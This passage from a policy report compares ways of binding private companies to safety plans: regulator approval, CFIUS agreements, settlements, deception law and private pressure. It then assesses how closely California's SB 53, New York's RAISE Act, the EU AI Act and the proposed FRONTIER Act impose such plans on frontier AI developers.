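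Trade associations can use a similar process. Under Article 40 of the GDPR, an association can draft a code of conduct for its industry. The regulator gives an opinion on the draft and approves it if the safeguards are sufficient. An accredited body monitors the companies that join and can suspend or exclude them. Companies not subject to the GDPR can join by making binding commitments, for instance in a contract. A shared code saves small companies from writing their own, although it will fit each of them less well.

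The main weakness of binding corporate rules as a model for safety plans is that a company can avoid them. Most groups can instead use standard contract clauses written by the European Commission, which need no regulator's approval. The long comment process therefore applies mainly to large groups that expect to benefit from one set of rules. The process is still in use. The EDPB gave opinions on draft decisions in 2025 and in January 2026 issued recommendations for firms that process data for others. But a safety regulator that wanted to read every plan would have to remove the easier alternatives.

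### Agreements backed by a power to block

Government can also bargain with a company if it can stop something the company wants to do. Aircraft certificates and export licences give it this leverage. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, has similar leverage over many foreign investments in American businesses. The president can block an investment that threatens national security, or order the investor to sell. CFIUS can instead let the deal proceed under a mitigation agreement that reduces the danger.

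T-Mobile US, which the German company Deutsche Telekom controls, signed one of these agreements in 2018 as part of its merger with Sprint. CFIUS later found that between August 2020 and June 2021 T-Mobile had failed to take appropriate measures to prevent unauthorized access to certain sensitive data. It had also failed to report some incidents promptly, which delayed the committee's investigation. CFIUS concluded that the violations had harmed national security, and in 2024 it settled the case for a $60 million penalty.

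This was the largest penalty in the committee's history, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024), and CFIUS broke with its past practice by naming the company. T-Mobile said that technical problems had affected a few requests for information from law enforcement agencies. The penalty was roughly a quarter of T-Mobile's average daily revenue that year. The company may have worried more about the publicity and about having a harder time with CFIUS in future deals.

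Mitigation agreements can change how a company governs itself. One company had agreed to have a security director and a board committee on government security. It paid $8.5 million after its majority shareholders organized the removal of all the independent directors, which left nobody to do either job. Another company paid $990,000 for twice failing to keep a statement about its foreign ownership on its website. Customers who did not know about the foreign owner could not protect their data from it.

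CFIUS can also reopen its review of a completed deal in some circumstances, ask a court for an injunction, or require a company to notify it of future deals for up to five years. For a minor first offence, it may send only a letter recording the violation, which can count against the company later.

In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a writer whose team at CFIUS negotiated these agreements explains that the law requires them to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. A government lawyer would therefore change "should" to "shall", because nobody can prove that a company has broken a promise about what it should do.

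For most of its history, CFIUS rarely penalized anyone. It issued six penalties in the 18 months before August 2024, three times as many as between 1975 and 2022, according to officials quoted in Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Fined $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access* (2024). As of July 2026, its public list showed no penalties after 2024. Companies could have been complying better, or CFIUS could have gone back to rarely penalizing them, and its secrecy makes it hard to tell which.

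The bigger limitation is that CFIUS can act only when a foreign investor is involved. It has no comparable power over an American company that raises all its money from American investors, however dangerous that company's work is.

### Settling an enforcement case

A company that may have broken the law has a reason to sign an agreement that ends the case. Consociate, a private firm that administers health plans, discovered in January 2021 that ransomware had encrypted some of its systems. The attackers had got in six months earlier through phishing and had reached a server with information about 136,539 people. HHS concluded that Consociate had never properly assessed its security risks.

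In December 2025 Consociate agreed to pay $225,000 and follow a two-year corrective action plan, without admitting liability. The settlement, published by HHS, incorporates the plan by reference. Consociate has 30 days to propose how it will assess its risks, and 60 days after HHS approves the method to submit the assessment. If HHS recommends changes, Consociate has 30 days to revise, and this repeats until HHS approves. Consociate then has 60 days to write a risk management plan, which HHS reviews in the same way, and 30 days after approval to put that plan into effect.

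HHS has set itself no deadline for these comments. Even if it replied immediately and asked for no revisions, Consociate could take 180 days to put the plan into effect, which is about a quarter of the two years. Each slow reply further shortens the time HHS has to supervise the plan in operation.

If Consociate breaches the plan and does not correct the breach, HHS can pursue the original violations again. Consociate has also agreed not to count the intervening time towards the legal deadline for bringing that case. Without a government contract, HHS has no payment to withhold, so it instead holds back part of what the company wanted from the settlement.

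Few safety schemes for private companies come as close to the full five-part arrangement as Consociate's settlement. The flow-down part comes from the HIPAA rules, which already require Consociate to bind its subcontractors. But nearly five years passed between the discovery of the attack and the settlement. A settlement can improve a company after something has gone wrong, but it would be a poor way to prevent a first disaster.

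A consent order is a more formal version, in which an agency or court issues an order that the company has accepted. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that a court can approve a settlement giving broader relief than it could have ordered after a trial, if the terms fit the dispute and the purpose of the law. An agency can therefore sometimes get a company to agree to a safety plan that the agency had no clear power to impose. The company still needs a reason to settle, so the agency must have a plausible case against it.

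### Broken promises as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that breaks a published promise, because the FTC Act forbids deceptive business practices. The FTC must generally show that the company made a claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers and affect their choices. It does not have to show that the company had a contract with the people it misled.

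Facebook told users that they could limit who saw their information, but apps used by their friends could still collect some of it. A consent order with the FTC, which became final in 2012, required Facebook to set up a privacy programme and have an independent assessor examine it every two years for 20 years. The FTC later alleged that Facebook had broken the order, partly by misleading users about the same kind of sharing, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion. The assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, had found the programme's controls effective during a period when Facebook already knew that a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had improperly obtained users' data.

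The FTC usually cannot fine a company for its first deceptive promise, but if the company later breaks an FTC order, the fine can exceed $50,000 per violation. A company can therefore often break a promise once at fairly low cost, unless another law applies or someone sues.

An order can also be too vague to enforce. The FTC ordered LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain a "reasonably designed" data security programme, and in 2018 an appeals court threw out the order because it did not specify what the company had to do. A detailed plan approved by the regulator could supply the specifics that the order lacked.

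A company can also deceive its investors about safety. After a dam at one of Vale's mines in Brazil collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that the company had misled investors about the safety of its dams. Vale agreed in 2023 to pay $55.9 million. The SEC could bring a case about a mine in Brazil because Vale sold securities in the United States. However, a company with a few private shareholders publishes much less for investors to rely on.

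Deception law also gives companies a reason not to make promises. A company that promises to test every product and skips half the tests may be liable, while a competitor that never promised any tests is not. A company can also normally withdraw a promise going forward, provided it does so openly. Lawyers will therefore tend to advise companies to publish modest plans with many exceptions, unless a statute specifies what the plans must contain.

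### Insurers, lenders and customers

Private companies can demand safety plans from each other without any new law. An insurer can refuse to cover a factory until its own engineer has inspected the boilers, as American boiler insurers have done since the 1860s. A customer can require a good safety record before buying from a supplier.

Lenders have one of the more developed systems. Under the Equator Principles, which a group of banks launched in 2003, a company that borrows to build a large mine or dam must assess its environmental and social risks. For riskier projects, it must also write a management plan, let an independent consultant review the documents, and promise in the loan contract to follow the plan. If the company breaks that promise, the bank usually tries to agree on a remedy before it considers stronger action. On paper, this resembles the arrangement at an airport, with the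 bank in place of the FAA.

Card networks such as Visa require shops to meet a common data security standard, which they enforce through the contracts between shops and their banks. Target, an American retailer, passed its assessment in September 2013. Within about three months, hackers had used a refrigeration contractor's login to get into Target's network and steal some 40 million card numbers. The standard bound Target, but neither it nor Target's own contracts had made the contractor secure enough.

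Private pressure is weakest for the largest disasters, because no private party bears the whole loss. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. Halving that chance would cost $200 million a year and prevent $500 million of expected damage a year, so the public should want it done. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so halving the chance would save it only $50 million a year. An insurer whose policy pays at most $10 billion would make the same calculation.

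An insurer can also exclude a danger it does not understand. A company with enough cash can do without a bank loan, and many customers will accept a risk that falls on other people. Governments can correct some of this by requiring insurance, as they do for nuclear plants, but that again requires a statute.

### Limits under US law

An agency needs authority from Congress before it can demand a safety plan. For 40 years courts generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what such a statute means. It had already ruled in 2022 that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. An agency would therefore probably lose in court if it tried to regulate a large new industry under an old law about something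 else.

The government also may not use a benefit to control speech that has nothing to do with the benefit. The law at issue in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) funded groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, but required most of them to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some feared this would make it harder to work with sex workers. The Supreme Court struck down the condition for the American groups that had sued, because it went beyond limiting what federal money paid for and made them profess a belief that would also govern their privately funded work.

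This doctrine of unconstitutional conditions allows most safety plans, since a duty to cover a trench or test a valve doesn't require a company to profess a belief. An agency would have a weaker legal case if it offered a grant or permit only to companies that publicly endorsed the agency's view of a disputed risk.

A duty to write a plan can raise a free-speech problem. A California law required online companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, and to write a plan with a timetable for reducing the risk. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court kept this part of the law on hold because it made companies judge which lawful speech was harmful. The court indicated that a duty to report other kinds of risk to the government might be acceptable. A required plan about explosions or stolen data should therefore be much easier to defend in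 court than one about opinions. Requiring companies to publish their plans adds some legal risk, though courts have long accepted mandatory factual safety warnings.

The last limit is on private parties making rules for others. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set terms of employment for the rest. But in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private body helps calculate what companies must pay, because the government agency keeps the final decision. A safety plan that a company writes for itself mostly avoids this problem, but an industry code that bound competitors who had never agreed to it would need a regulator with real power to reject or change it.

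### Ranking the methods

The table ranks each method from 1 (best) to 6. Reach means how many private companies the method can cover, and speed means how soon it could create a duty. Except in the first row, the rankings assume that government already has the necessary powers. They are rough judgements, and neighbouring ranks are often close.

| Method | Reach | Speed | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
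| New statute requiring plans or contract clauses | 1: a whole class of companies | 6: often several years | 1: until the legislature or a court changes it |
| Approval of a company's own rules | 4: companies that want the permission | 4: several rounds of comments | 2: until the company or regulator ends it |
| Agreement backed by a power to block | 6: companies in the deals under review | 3: usually months | 3: as long as the agreement runs |
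| Settlement or consent order | 5: companies accused of a violation | 5: often years after the violation | 4: typically 2 to 20 years |
| Insurers, lenders and customers | 3: companies that need them | 2: the next loan, purchase or renewal | 5: until the contract ends |
| Deception law | 2: companies that make public claims | 1: when the company makes the claim | 6: until the company withdraws the claim |

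A statute is the best method overall because it can cover a company that wants nothing from government, has no foreign investors and has made no promises, which none of the other methods can reliably do. It can also combine the best features of the other methods by requiring approval of the plan, prescribing the terms of subcontracts, and letting the regulator penalize subcontractors directly. However, it is the slowest method. The European Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012, and it did not apply until May 2018.

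Regulator approval of a company's own rules ranks second because it gives the regulator the most influence over the text, but it works only if the law forbids something the company wants to do. Agreements backed by a power to block have the same strength but a narrower reach. Settlements can be just as detailed, but they usually come after the harm.

Private pressure and deception law rank last overall, but both can start working immediately, so a government waiting for a statute could reasonably use them in the meantime. It would have to be careful with deception law, because punishing companies for ambitious promises before the statute is in place could leave it with fewer promises to enforce.

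## How close do AI laws and agreements come?

None of the main AI laws and agreements in the United States and the European Union had all five parts of a binding safety plan by early December 2026. California and the EU expect frontier developers to have safety frameworks and can fine them, even if the developers sell nothing to government. They lack comment on drafts, approval and flow-down. A leading federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would have government approve the methods of a private organization that checks the developer, but not the developer's own framework.

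| Instrument | Required plan | Draft comment | Approval | Flow-down | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Yes | No | No | No express duty | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | No | No | No express duty | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes for companies that sign the Code; others must show that they comply by other means | No formal stage | No | None for the framework | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
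| Executive Order 14409 and federal testing agreements | No | Feedback on models, not plans | No | No | None |
| White House Accord | A promise of internal controls | No | No | No | None |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Yes | From a licensed private verifier, on a framework already in use | Only of the verifier's plan | Only to the verifier's subcontractors | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |

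### California's enforceable frameworks

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) reports that the law applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least $10^{26}$ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it.

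Under SB 53, a developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the law and faces a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer therefore cannot argue, as the coal operator did, that a company's own plan is not a legal standard. The state does not have to buy anything from the developer or prove that anyone relied on its promise.

The developer decides how strict the framework will be, which is the law's weakness. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover, such as how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, works with outside evaluators, and protects its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Officials neither comment on the draft nor have to approve it. Suppose one company promises that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and another promises to consider outside testing where appropriate. If both release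 a model without outside testing, only the first has clearly broken its framework.

A developer can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies therefore have a reason to promise little, as they do under deception law. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring every large developer to address the same subjects, but it doesn't set a minimum level of safety for most of those subjects.

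The penalty is also small. It depends on how severe the violation is, and $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. Bad publicity or a customer lawsuit would probably worry a developer more.

California learns some things that outsiders can't learn from reading the framework. Under SB 53, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law does not let the office veto a framework or a release.

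That leaves the state heavily dependent on employees to learn about breaches. Kodama and Chen explain that staff who assess or manage risk can tell the state's attorney general about a specific and substantial danger without retaliation. All California-based employees have similar protection if they reasonably believe that their employer has broken the law, which includes breaking the framework. An engineer who knows that a manager skipped a promised test can therefore report it without showing that the model is dangerous.

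SB 53 does not require developers to include their frameworks in their contracts. But a framework must explain how the developer will prevent both insiders and outsiders from transferring unreleased model weights. If the developer promises in its framework that everyone with access will use a secure device, and a contractor uses an ordinary laptop, the developer may have broken its own framework. The developer therefore has a reason to write the device rule into the contract, although the state does not check whether it has.

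### New York, Illinois and Utah

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to California's SB 53, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents instead of 15 days. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, without needing the state's approval, but the state could have challenged a decision to release. The governor negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to SB 53.

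Illinois legislators passed Senate Bill 315 in May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes the bill's aim as more transparency and accountability for the largest models.

A similar bill that failed in Utah would have required large developers to publish a safety plan, and also a child protection plan if they ran popular chatbots that minors might use. It cleared a state House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back. Because the White House opposed even a duty to publish a plan, requiring a state regulator's approval looks politically difficult for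 now.

### What the EU's AI Office sees and may demand

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning severe risks that could spread widely. Its threshold is $10^{25}$ computing operations, a tenth of California's. The Act applies to models offered in the EU, wherever they were trained. The Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that have signed its safety chapter. Meta has not signed and must demonstrate compliance in another way. The European Commission warns that such companies may face more requests for information.

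Under the Code, a company must have its framework ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the threshold, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It then has five business days to give the Commission's AI Office access to an unredacted copy. The office could therefore have the text for as little as a week before release. It may comment in that time but doesn't have to, and the company doesn't have to wait for an answer. The company must also give the office a report on the model's risks, normally by the day of release.

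The Code asks for more testing than California does. A developer should normally hire independent evaluators for each new frontier model unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. Kodama and Chen report that the Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release. The evaluators may also need versions of the model with few safeguards, to see what it could do if someone got around them. Although this provides outside scrutiny before release, the evaluators work for the developer and can't stop the release.

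Most of the powers the Act gives the AI Office are suited to intervening after something has gone wrong. The Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. The Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. These powers were due to take effect in August 2026, so little is known about how the Commission will use them.

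One provision is closer to a binding safety plan. Before requiring a developer to act, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with it. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding by formal decision. For example, if the office objected that a company's defences against theft were too weak, the company could promise to limit which staff can copy the model. Once the Commission had made that promise binding, the company could be fined for breaking it. But the process depends on the office identifying a problem, whereas an airport must get its plan approved even if nobody suspects one.

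European fines are also much larger. A company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. But violations are easier to prove in California, because the attorney general can compare what a developer did with what it promised. In Europe, the Code is voluntary, so breaking a framework is only evidence that a company may have failed in its duties under the Act.

### Voluntary review by the US government

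In early June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, titled Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Under the order, the government asks developers for early access to their models so that it can examine them, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The review is voluntary, and the order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

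That disclaimer is unsurprising, because Congress would generally have to authorise a licensing requirement. An executive order can tell federal agencies to offer a review, but developers can legally decline it.

The Commerce Department already had agreements of this kind. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let its AI Safety Institute examine major new models before and after release, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements. Technical suggestions made before release are useful because the developer can still change the model. But they concern the model, while the developer's safety framework also covers matters that testing may not reveal, such as who can override a failed test. The institute, which the department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, cannot delay a release, and FedScoop notes that Congress has never formally authorized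 it.

In September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord, in which the companies promised internal controls and outside audits. The Accord is not legally enforceable. A company that publicly claimed to follow it while ignoring it might face a deception case, but that would depend on what the company had claimed.

### A landlord's conditions that lasted six months

In January 2025 President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to find sites on federal land where private companies could build large AI data centres. Companies that leased the land would have had to meet security requirements, and the order provided for evaluating the national security risks of models developed there.

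This could have worked much like a rocket company's negotiations with a Space Force range. Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before it had produced a working example, although his administration continued with plans to lease land for data centres. The order would have covered few companies, because a developer could avoid its terms by building on private land. Land ownership would also have been an odd basis for regulating a model.

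### Export controls and the Pentagon dispute

In June 2026, export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline until the company accepted security commitments. The government had leverage without being a customer, as it does with a CFIUS agreement. Export rules can also affect business within the United States, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national there can count as exporting it.

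Export controls can quickly bring a company into negotiations, but they are poorly suited to obtaining a safety plan. Because they exist mainly to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries, they are a natural way to demand better protection against theft, but not to address a danger that would arise equally if only Americans used the model. Taking a model offline also affects customers who had nothing to do with the problem, so officials may hesitate to do it over a modest defect in a plan.

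The dispute with the Pentagon was over how the military could use Anthropic's models. Anthropic wanted to keep contract terms that barred their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, and that current AI was not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement. The Defense Department wanted to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose. It denied planning either use, and argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate.

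Anthropic refused to change the terms. In late February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with defence contractors. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, finding that the company would probably prove that the government was punishing it for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different statute. The L.A. Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) described Hegseth as still angry in July.

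Anthropic did not give in, even though losing a customer as large as the US government is expensive. An AI developer with many private customers can survive without federal contracts more easily than the company running a nuclear weapons laboratory. The Pentagon was also using its purchasing power to try to remove restrictions. A customer negotiates for what it wants from a product, which may have little to do with protecting the public.

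### The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It developed from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft they had released in June. The bill relies on Congress's power over interstate commerce, so it would cover developers that sell nothing to the government.

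The bill's duties increase with a developer's size, measured over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has earned more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has earned more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. The spending test matters because a company could train a dangerous model before it has much to sell.

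The bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, as California's SB 53 does. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law and review them every year. This could fix the main weakness of SB 53, because a regulator could require a particular level of testing or security from every large developer. However, the section that imposes the duty and its penalty lists the framework's contents without mentioning the Under Secretary's requirements. A court would probably read the section and the requirements together, but a developer could contest a fine by arguing that the penalty does not cover breaches of those requirements.

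Each large developer would also have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed its framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of a violation and ask a court to order compliance. A developer that ignored its framework for a month could therefore face a penalty of up to $30 million, while California's law caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

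One requirement in the bill resembles a licence. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. But the statement would cover matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contact details, and Commerce would collect it without judging whether the company's work is safe.

Government approval would reach the developer only indirectly, through an independent verification organization that a very large developer would have to hire to judge whether its framework and safeguards are good enough. The auditor checks whether a company kept its promises, while the verifier also checks whether those promises were adequate. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk partly as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more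 than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

To get a licence, the verifier would have to submit a plan explaining its tests and methods, how it would recommend corrections, and which subcontractors it would use. The Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate. Commerce could revoke the licence if the verifier departed seriously from the plan, lost its independence or used obsolete methods.

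One reason to use private verifiers is that Commerce might struggle to hire enough experts to assess every framework. Verifiers could also compete to develop better tests. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, argues that AI changes too quickly for a testing method to be written into a statute. But the developer chooses and pays the verifier. Even with conflict-of-interest rules, a verifier with few possible clients will not want a reputation for being difficult.

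The bill tries to counter this pressure. Commerce could revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turned out to be inadequately protected. The verifier would have a defence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make, which gives it a good reason to put criticism in writing. But the bill would also protect it from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. Injured people would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so a verifier that was only careless would probably not have to pay them.

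### When the verifier and developer disagree

At least every six months, a verifier would have to send a report to Commerce and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the verifier what it had done or intended to do about any recommended corrections. The verifier would have seven days to say whether that was enough. The developer would have to send Commerce this opinion and a summary of the findings within 30 days of receiving the report.

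This is similar to the written comments and annotated replies in airport planning, except that the developer would already be using the framework and could continue to use it with a comment unresolved. Suppose the verifier found that a company's test for assistance with biological weapons was too easy to pass. The company could reply that it intended to keep the test, and the verifier could call that reply inadequate. The company would have to submit its reply on time and describe it honestly, but the bill's main penalty for very large developers does not cover refusing to make the correction.

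Commerce could order a new assessment at any time, or raise the minimum requirements for the whole industry. It might also be able to make some corrections compulsory by rule. The bill tells it to specify "circumstances mandating corrective action", although that phrase appears in a list of rules for licensing verifiers. Otherwise, it would have to wait until the danger was imminent. Fathom supports the bill but wants government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early.

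### Emergency orders

If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict or stop its development, release or internal use. The Secretary would normally notify the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step in an emergency by giving written reasons.

A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request and would bear the burden of justifying the order. A final order could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding each time. A court could review the final order but generally could not suspend the provisional one.

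The order would have to describe any correction that could remove the danger, and it could allow use of the model only with certain safeguards. In an emergency, Commerce could therefore impose detailed safety terms on a company it did not buy from. The *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office sets out a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. The bill also provides for up to ten years in prison for wilful violations.

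These orders would also bind anyone who knew about them and helped the developer continue the prohibited activity. A data centre that knowingly kept running a suspended model could therefore face a penalty even if its contract with the developer had no safety terms. The bill has little else on the developer's contractors. The annual auditor would have to examine how well the developer's senior staff ensure that its employees and contractors follow the framework, but the developer would not have to put the framework into its contracts.

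The bill does have a strong flow-down rule for verifiers. Any subcontractor that performs part of an assessment would take on all the verifier's duties for that work, and the verifier would also remain responsible. Congress could use much the same wording for a developer's contractors.

Emergency orders would also become the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if officials tried to use another power for that reason. This would make it harder to repeat what happened with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although officials might still use export controls if they gave a different reason, such as preventing theft by a foreign government.

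### Bills that could delay a release

Two other proposals come closer to requiring approval before release, but both focus on the model instead of the company's safety plan. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* contrasts this compulsory programme with companies' earlier voluntary commitments.

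The American AI Security Act would tie deployment to recommendations from the National Security Agency. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The Department of Energy's 90-day rule for worker safety plans works similarly, but the consequences of a missed deadline could be harder to reverse for AI, because nobody can get back every copy of a model's weights once they are published. For such a release, it would be safer to let the agency extend its deadline if it gave reasons, as the railroad regulator can.

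Testing a finished model also leaves out much of what a safety plan would cover. A dangerous model can cause harm while the developer is still using it internally, or thieves can steal it before testing starts. Any mandatory test would therefore work better alongside a framework that applied from the start of training.

### Whether states could require approval

The most disputed part of the FRONTIER Act is preemption, meaning it would override state laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set terms for their own purchases.

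The bill's section on outside verification specifically covers state requirements that a developer get certification "or other approval" as a condition of developing or releasing a model. The bill would not require federal approval of a developer's framework, and it would probably prevent states from requiring approval either. A state that wanted to copy the FAA's review of airport plans would have to work around or challenge that section.

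The bill's effect on existing laws is less clear. The word "new" could mean that SB 53 would survive because California passed it first. But Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A company would have a strong incentive to ask a court which reading is right.

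Opposition began with the June discussion draft, which covered more areas of state law. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that overriding state laws would be a "generational mistake", because states have acted when Congress has not. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project made a similar objection in the Washington Examiner. More than 200 state legislators signed a letter against the draft.

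The July bill covered fewer subjects, and Lori Trahan's office said this won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge. But the sponsors also removed the expiry date on preemption, which had helped the states. Under the June draft, preemption would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. Fiefia, the Utah legislator, thought even three years was "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

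The July bill also left out whistleblower protections that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found in the draft. That is a significant loss if the law depends on companies following their own frameworks, because an auditor who visits once a year may miss problems that employees know about.

Supporters see the bill as a large improvement on voluntary promises. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, told the L.A. Times that it was a "positive step". According to Saxena, Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said that both large AI developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside auditing. Technology companies have generally wanted a single national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads an industry association, told Keith's panel that differing state rules could be especially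 costly for small businesses. That argument is weaker for this bill, because a small business is unlikely to spend $1 billion on AI development.

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would reverse the bill's earlier position on state law. States could keep or pass more protective laws, an approach the summary calls "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A state approval requirement might then survive if it were judged more protective, but an approval process with a weak standard and a short deadline could be less protective than an unapproved framework with strong safeguards.

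The revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. These details come from a Politico report described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

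Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which should help a stricter bill. But the old Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed. The new majorities, at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects Democrats to push for safety legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

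## What would such a plan look like for an AI developer?

If Congress wanted frontier developers to have approved safety plans, it could choose among several published designs. They differ mainly on whether the regulator should examine each new model or how the whole company works. All of them would need a new statute to cover a developer that sells nothing to the government. RAND, a research organization, has described one alternative for AI security in which the government would authorize developers for federal use, but a developer with no federal customers could ignore it.

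### What present frameworks leave open

A regulator would start with the safety frameworks developers have already written, most of which are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

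One criterion was whether a company had defined its risk tolerance, meaning the most harm it will accept and how likely that harm may be. A company could express this as a number of deaths from biological weapons, for instance. All twelve companies scored below 25% on this criterion, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also used phrases like "may consider" for major decisions such as pausing development.

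The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation results it had promised in its framework. The criteria were deliberately demanding. The researchers' organization, SaferAI, had also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third. The scores predate the new policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026. The exact ranking therefore deserves little weight, but anyone can read the frameworks to check that their wording is vague.

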